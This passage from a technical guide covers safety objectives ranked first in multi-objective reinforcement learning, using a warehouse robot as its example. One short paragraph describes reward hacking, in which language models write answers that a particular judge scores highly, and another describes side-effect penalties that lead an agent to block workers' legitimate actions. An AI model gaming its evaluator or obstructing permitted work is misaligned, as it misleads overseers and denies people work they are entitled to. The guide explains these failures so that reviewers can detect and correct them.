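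This doesn't prove that weighted sums are better in general. The performance score is a weighted combination in which one unit of side effects counts as much as 10 to 50 units of task reward, so a weighted sum with a suitable weight almost reproduces it. The table also reports performance during learning, whereas after learning Smith and colleagues found very little difference between the ranking and the best of the new methods they were testing.

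The nine settings also show how the ranking responds to changes in reward scale. On Sokoban, multiplying the task reward by anything from 0.01 to 100 left the ranking's score between 10.76 and 10.88, but dividing the side-effect reward by ten reduced it to −14.95, probably because the fixed threshold had become too lenient.

One of the new methods replaces the threshold with a smooth curve. It transforms each action value $x$ into

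$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x>0,\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and adds the results. A value of 3 becomes about 1.4 and a value of −3 becomes about −19, so losses count much more than gains. With the original rewards, this method scored 6.54 on breakable bottles but −10.29 on Sokoban.

To find out why the agent with the smooth curve learned faster on breakable bottles, Smith and colleagues rounded the side-effect values before transforming them. The agent scored 6.61 with rounding to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 to the nearest 1, and 1.39 to the nearest 100. This supports their explanation that a threshold slows learning by removing information about small improvements. A designer whose ranked agent learns too slowly could try the smooth curve, but would have to check the scale of both rewards.

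Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles* implements both bottle tasks, so a reviewer can practise the comparison there before spending time on a real robot.

### How many trials a safety limit needs

Even a long run without a collision leaves some doubt about the true collision rate. If the probability of a collision in one shift is $p$, the robot completes $n$ independent shifts without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

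$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Checking a limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 shifts without a collision, and checking a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. For the warehouse limit of 5%, 60 shifts are enough.

A safe robot with a true collision rate of 0.5%, half the limit of 1%, still has a 78% chance of failing such a test by having at least one collision in 300 shifts. The reviewer can allow for one collision by planning about 470 shifts from the start, or for two by planning about 630. Policy B, with a true rate of 3%, has only a 16% chance of completing 60 shifts without a collision. The reviewer needs roughly 650 shifts to have an 80% chance of showing that B meets the 5% limit.

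These numbers assume independent shifts. Three hundred simulated shifts with the same starting position and the same traffic provide much less evidence. The reviewer should also choose the policy before the final test. If 20 policies each have a collision rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them completes 300 shifts without a collision. A reviewer who chooses a policy based on such a result should test it again on new shifts.

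The robot must also receive the same signals in use as in the test. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent with non-linear preferences, such as a threshold, may have to take into account the rewards it has already received. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, it then needs to keep receiving rewards after deployment. Suppose the warehouse robot has a collision limit per shift and slows down as it approaches the limit. If only the training robots have collision sensors, the robots in use will always drive as if they had had no collisions.

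### When the top-ranked measure is wrong

All four checks depend on accurate measurements. An error in the top-ranked measure is especially dangerous because no lower objective can offset it, however large the harm.

Suppose the safety measure registers only contact with the robot's front bumper. Policy E drives backwards and hits a worker in one shift out of five, but the bumper registers a collision in only one shift out of a thousand. E's measured safety is 0.999, so a strict order ranks it above policy A, at 0.99. A lower-ranked reward for avoiding complaints from workers would favour A, but it only breaks ties on measured safety, so E would rank above A even if it reversed into someone on every shift.

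With a weighted sum, the complaints could change the result. If the weight on measured safety is 178, E's advantage is worth only 1.6 points, and a larger loss from complaints would outweigh it. If the weight is 100,000, the advantage is worth 900 points, and the weighted sum has much the same problem as the ranking.

A threshold can also help. At 0.95, A and E tie on measured safety, so A wins on complaints. This works only if the better policy still meets the threshold on the faulty measure.

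*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that a penalty for side effects can encourage an agent to prevent every irreversible change, including changes that others make. If this penalty ranked first, a warehouse robot might stop a worker from opening a sealed pallet, no matter how many deliveries were delayed as a result.

Krakovna and colleagues trace these incentives to the baseline state the penalty compares the environment with and to how it measures the difference. A reviewer can test the baseline by keeping the robot switched off while people work normally. The baseline is wrong if the penalty rises whenever a worker opens a pallet.

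Designers may also fail to anticipate a side effect. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein therefore learn a penalty for side effects from feedback given while the agent is working, and then plan with a lexicographic order and slack. They report that this reduced harmful side effects in three test domains. For the warehouse robot, workers could provide the feedback by marking unsafe shifts, especially those with high measured safety but many complaints.

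Researchers call behaviour *reward hacking* if it earns a high measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. Language models can do this by writing answers that a particular judge scores highly. In Leng and colleagues' writing task, for example, the primary reward depends on which criteria a judge model marks as met. A ranking or gate makes the judge's errors more serious because it gives the judge's score priority over other rewards, so a reviewer should have a second judge or human readers score the same answers.

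### Matching symptoms to causes

An agent that does nothing may be following its ranking correctly, because inaction is often the safest policy. Or it may have stopped only because random exploration makes every useful action look risky. The reviewer can distinguish these cases by continuing training with less exploration. If the agent starts working again, the threshold may be fine.

If an agent alternates between behaviours, the reviewer should test several saved versions of its policy. If each version behaves consistently but successive versions differ, training is the cause. If a single version alternates, it may be mixing policies to meet a threshold on average, and the owner must decide whether that is acceptable.

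Noisy action values are a common cause of changes in an agent's choices during training. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.95 and two actions have true safety values of 0.951 and 0.949. Errors of just over 0.001 can reverse which action passes, and the robot may take a different route as a result. Vamplew and colleagues identified this interaction between noise and non-linear action selection in their low-impact experiments. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* also found that noisy values had a critical effect on stability and convergence.

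Skalse and colleagues offer a partial remedy with a version of their method that keeps two tables per reward. It uses one table to choose the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value, which reduces overestimation of noisy values. But an estimate close to the threshold can still fall on either side of it.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Inaction is best for the top objective; the threshold is too high; exploration makes every useful action look risky | Allow slack or lower the threshold; explore less late in training |
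| The agent moves but never finishes | Under the threshold, waiting ties with making progress | Add past rewards to the state, or train the policy directly |
| The agent ignores lower objectives | Ties are too rare; a higher threshold is unattainable | Increase the slack; compare the threshold with runs on that objective alone |
| The agent only just meets the safety threshold and has too many collisions | The threshold is too low | Raise it, then repeat the safety trials |
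| The top objective is well below its level when trained alone | Lower rewards interfere; training stalled | Check the multipliers, projection or gate; train for longer |
| The agent alternates between behaviours | Noisy values near a threshold; abrupt switching; deliberate mixing | Collect more data per update; use a band that narrows over time; forbid mixing if each run matters |
| Behaviour changes after an update to the rewards or the discount factor | The threshold no longer fits the scale | Recalculate the threshold, preferably per hour or per task |
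| Measured safety is high but people report harm | The top-ranked measure is wrong | Correct the measure with independent observations before retraining |
| The agent passes its tests but breaks limits in use | It no longer receives the rewards it needs to remember; conditions differ from the tests | Restore the signals; repeat the trials under real conditions |
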